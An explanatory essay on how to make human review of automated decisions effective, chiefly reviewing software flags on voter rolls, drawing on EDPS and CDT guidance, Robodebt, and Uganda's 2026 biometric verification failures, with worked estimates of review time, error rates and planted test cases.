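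The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the same four conditions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two government programs that failed to meet them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override the software, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with welfare claims, staff had the power to stop a wrong debt notice. Many sent the notices without a proper check because their targets were based on the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

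### Evidence, time and training

A reviewer checking a citizenship flag needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as the registration form, the driver's license file and any passport record. The reviewer should also see the date of the federal record behind the flag. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommends that staff see the raw information a person submitted as well as the system's interpretation of it. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for this evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

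Both organizations also suggest that reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's result. This is easy to arrange when checking signatures, but anyone working through a list of flagged voters already knows that the software flagged them. The office could mix in some voters whom the software didn't flag, so that reviewers can't assume there is something wrong with every file.

To give reviewers enough time, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want the number of staff to grow with the number of cases, and they warn against rewarding speed. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during a review. Neither source gives the number of minutes a case should take, but an office can find out by timing some careful reviews before it sets the quota.

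The guidance differs most on training. Sterz and colleagues don't include competence among their four conditions because they see it as something that helps a reviewer meet them. The EDPS treats expertise as a separate requirement and wants trainees to study cases the system got wrong, citing research in which this reduced automation bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think it is still unclear what training staff at benefits agencies need, and tell agencies to monitor whether their training works. An election office could follow both recommendations by showing new reviewers some of its past false flags and then testing whether they can spot others.

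### Authority and written reasons

Reviewers also need to be able to clear a voter without risking trouble for themselves. The booth officer in West Bengal who delivered a notice for every flag knew the local voters but had good reason not to use that knowledge. The EDPS checklist calls for a job description that explicitly allows overrides and a formal "stop-the-line" power, which lets a reviewer halt the whole system over a suspected widespread fault without fear of reprisal. With that power, the Missouri clerk who found a new citizen's form second in her pile could have paused the entire list.

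EDPS wants organizations to record and analyze every override, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want to know when, why and for whom staff changed a result. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns that people who have to file a report after an override may let a wrong result stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. This risk arises mainly when only overrides require extra work. If reviewers fill in the same short form either way, listing the records they searched and what they found, confirming a flag takes as much effort as clearing it. The form also gives the voter reasons to contest.

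The federal agency that advises American election offices gives them less help. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) calls for human review of all AI outputs, but its examples are tasks such as writing social media posts, scheduling poll workers and forecasting turnout. It advises offices not to start with legal determinations and never to enter individual voter registration information into AI tools. An office that followed this advice would have few AI flags to review but would still have flags from ordinary record matching, which the guide doesn't discuss. EDPS counts software with fixed rules as automated decision-making, so the EDPS advice applies to those flags too.

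EDPS also accepts that when a system produces a very large number of outputs, people may have to check only a sample, although this usually reveals harm only after it has happened. For voter rolls, it therefore makes sense to sample the voters whom the software passed but review every flag that could lead to someone losing their registration.

### A county with 2,000 flags

Suppose a county's software flags 2,000 voters, of whom 800 are eligible. Two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every case, so the work takes

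2,000 × 2 × 20 minutes = 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 hours

Six people with six productive hours a day need about 37 working days. If the last voters to receive a notice have 30 days to reply, the whole process takes nearly 12 weeks. For an election in early November, an American county would have to start in mid-May to finish before the 90-day ban on systematic removals begins.

If the review catches 90% of the false flags, 80 eligible voters still receive a notice. If half of them respond, the county removes the other 40. Now suppose the county is in a hurry and assigns each case to one reviewer for five minutes. Six reviewers finish in less than a week, but they catch only 50% of the false flags.

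| Review | Staff hours | Eligible voters who receive a notice | Eligible voters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Hurried | 167 | 400 | 200 |
| Careful | 1,333 | 80 | 40 |

The careful review takes 1,167 more hours and saves 160 more registrations, or about seven hours for each. Clearer letters would help too, but they can't make up for a hurried review. Even if three-quarters of the 400 voters replied, the county would remove 100 eligible people.

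The result also depends on what the county does when its two reviewers disagree. Suppose each of them would catch 70% of the false flags alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either reviewer can clear a voter, they miss a false flag only when both of them miss it, so together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

If both have to agree before the county clears anyone, they catch

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

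Under the second rule, adding a reviewer to a one-person review makes it worse. In practice the two figures would be closer, because people tend to find the same cases difficult.

The EDPS checklist calls for at least two people to check decisions with legal effects independently, and for a documented way to settle disagreements, but it doesn't say whose decision should stand. Colorado settles disagreements about signatures in the voter's favor, which seems right for voter rolls too, although it would leave more ineligible voters on the rolls. If each reviewer mistakenly clears 5% of the 1,200 ineligible voters, the pair will clear about 117 of them when one opinion is enough, but only three when both must agree.

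### Testing reviewers with known cases

A county can't see which false flags its reviewers missed, so it doesn't know what share they catch. It can measure that share by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission similarly suggests testing AI forecasts on past events first.

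The county could add 100 flags on voters it knows to be eligible, such as people who answered an earlier year's notice with a passport. The files should look as they did before those voters replied, with any other evidence where a reviewer would normally find it. These cases would add about 67 hours of work, or two days for the team.

If the reviewers catch 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 83% to 95%. They have probably missed between 40 and 136 of the 800 real false flags, and the county will remove between 20 and 68 eligible voters if half of those missed respond. Catching only 50 of the 100 would imply a rate of about 40% to 60%, so the test is large enough to distinguish the careful review from the hurried one.

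The set of planted cases is too small to rank individual reviewers. If two people review every case, each of the six reviewers would see about 33 planted cases. A reviewer who caught 30 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

The planted cases also have to be as hard as the real ones. If every planted voter has a passport record that takes a minute to find, the test will overstate how many false flags reviewers catch among people whose only proof is a parent's papers at home. If all the planted voters were eligible, a reviewer who cleared everyone would get a perfect score, so the county should also plant some voters it knows to be ineligible. Somebody outside the review team must keep the list of planted cases and remove those cases before any letters go out. The EDPS checklist allows such tests only where they don't affect the people concerned or make reviewers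 perform worse.

### Warning signs in the records

Between tests, a supervisor can look for signs that reviewers have stopped checking, such as near-total agreement with the software. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS says this raises questions about how independent their judgment was. The agreement rate means little unless the software's precision is also known. In the invented county, where 800 of the flags were false, 95% agreement would mean that reviewers had cleared only 100 voters.

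Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise managers to investigate when staff suddenly start overriding the software less often. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the data may have improved. For example, when the federal citizenship check gained access to passport records, it produced fewer false flags for reviewers to overturn. A steady override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing good work, since Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed.

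Very short review times are another warning sign, especially for confirmed flags. A good reviewer can clear a voter in 20 seconds if a passport record comes up at once, but before confirming a flag, they have to search every available source for such a document. Someone who confirms flags faster than they clear them probably isn't searching.

Identical written reasons can also have an innocent explanation. If one outdated file caused 300 false flags, a reviewer would correctly give the same reason for clearing all 300 voters. Reasons for confirming flags are more worrying when they repeat the software's message and include nothing from the voter's file.

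Each of these signs is a reason to have someone else reopen a random batch of the reviewer's cases, though none proves that a review has failed. If that person finds evidence the reviewer missed, the office should ask why before it blames anyone. The records may have been hard to open, or the quota may have been too high.

### When to stop using a tool

The EDPS holds that an organization should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or prevent harm. The county's software seems to fit that description, since 800 of its 2,000 flags were false. But if the county stops using the software entirely, it also loses the flags that correctly identified 1,200 ineligible voters.

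The review forms may show a better option, which is to drop a rule that produces most of the false flags. Suppose 700 of the flags came from a rule that relies on old immigration records, and 560 of those were false. The other rules produced 1,300 flags, of which 240 were false. Dropping the immigration rule would spare the county 70% of its false flags and about 467 hours of review, but the county would miss 140 ineligible voters. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make the same point about benefits software, arguing that if a system keeps making the same mistake about a group of people, senior staff should correct the system rather than expect caseworkers to fix each case.

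Before it sees the list, the county should decide what results would make it stop, because afterwards officials may have announced the number of flags and be reluctant to withdraw them. The exact figures are a matter of judgment, but the county could, for instance, suspend any rule if more than a quarter of its first 200 flags prove false, and suspend all removals if reviewers catch fewer than 80 of the 100 planted cases. It should also run a new test whenever the software or its data changes, since the reviewers' training may no longer match the mistakes the software makes.

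Sometimes the tool is good enough but the office has too few people to check its flags in time. For benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a decision in the applicant's favor when review falls behind. An election office can do the same by keeping flagged voters on the roll, with the right to vote, until somebody has examined their cases. In West Bengal, voters whose cases the judges hadn't reached could not vote.

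### When the voter is already at the polling station

On election day, nobody has 40 minutes to investigate a flag while a line forms. A provisional ballot moves the review to the days before the count becomes final. If 20 of the 40 eligible people the county removed turn up to vote, checking their ballots at 40 minutes each takes about 13 hours. But the ballots count only if reviewers find the evidence they missed before, so the office should give these cases to different people and let voters bring documents.

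Provisional ballots work much less well when a machine fails for everyone, because the office would have to investigate every voter at the polling place. In that case, staff need another way to check identities on the spot, as Uganda's presidential and parliamentary election on January 15, 2026, showed.

Three weeks earlier, the government had issued rules on biometric voter verification kits, which scan a voter's card and compare the voter's fingerprint with the one on record. Uganda's *Electoral Commission (Adoption and Manner of Use of Biometric Voter Verification System)* (2025) regulations require a kit at every polling station. If a fingerprint doesn't match, the official in charge has to use the kit's camera for face recognition. Etyang (2026) reported in *Fingerprints not found! Machine fails Museveni during Uganda polls* that the kit didn't recognize President Yoweri Museveni's fingerprints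 but accepted a scan of his face.

The regulations include no instructions for what to do if the kit doesn't work. But an official in charge who fails to use it as prescribed commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 120,000 shillings, up to three months in prison, or both. An official whose kit had failed therefore had good reason to wait for instructions, even with a long line outside.

Observers from the Eastern Africa Standby Force (EASF), a regional security organization, found that the kits failed in most of the polling stations they visited. Officials couldn't log in because the system couldn't verify their credentials. Voting should have started at 7 a.m., but these stations opened at about 10 on average. The German broadcaster DW, citing the news agency AFP, reported that one station outside Kampala started four hours late.

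Uganda's Electoral Commission then told officials to start voting immediately with the National Voters Register wherever a kit failed to start (*Guidance on Verification of Voters at Polling Stations*, 2026). Anyone in line by 4 p.m. could still vote, and the commission later extended this deadline to 5 p.m. (Etukuri and Karugaba, 2026). A station that opened at 10 was therefore open for seven hours instead of nine. The extra hour did not help people who had gone home or to work. A nationwide internet blackout, which had begun two days earlier and hindered the observers' communications, may also have delayed news of the order.

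Accounts of the cause differ. Simon Byabakama, the commission's chair, said the kits had not worked as expected in many areas, for technical reasons the commission was still investigating. A week later, Nile Post's *EC Says BVVK Machines Worked in 16 Districts, Faults Logistical Challenges* (2026) quoted anonymous sources who blamed administrative and logistical gaps and said the kits had worked wherever officials used them. These accounts may partly describe the same problem, since a working kit is useless if nobody can log in to it. Opposition leaders accused the government of deliberately delaying the vote in their strongholds, which officials denied. According to New Vision, Byabakama said reports of failures came from all over the country.

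The switch to the register let people vote but removed a protection. DW called it a setback for pro-democracy activists, who had pushed for biometric checks to prevent rigging. Voting in someone else's name is easier with a manual check, so anyone who wanted to do that would have a reason to make the machines fail. Officials can limit this risk by checking identity cards and marking each voter admitted without a biometric check. Investigators can later compare the number of manual checks with the number of ballots and look into any station where they differ.

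Byabakama argued that biometric verification isn't the only legal way to identify voters. If that's right, the commission could have given officials a printed register before election day and told them how long to wait for a working kit before using it. An official who could switch to the register after, say, 15 minutes, without risking prison, would not have needed to wait for an order from the capital.
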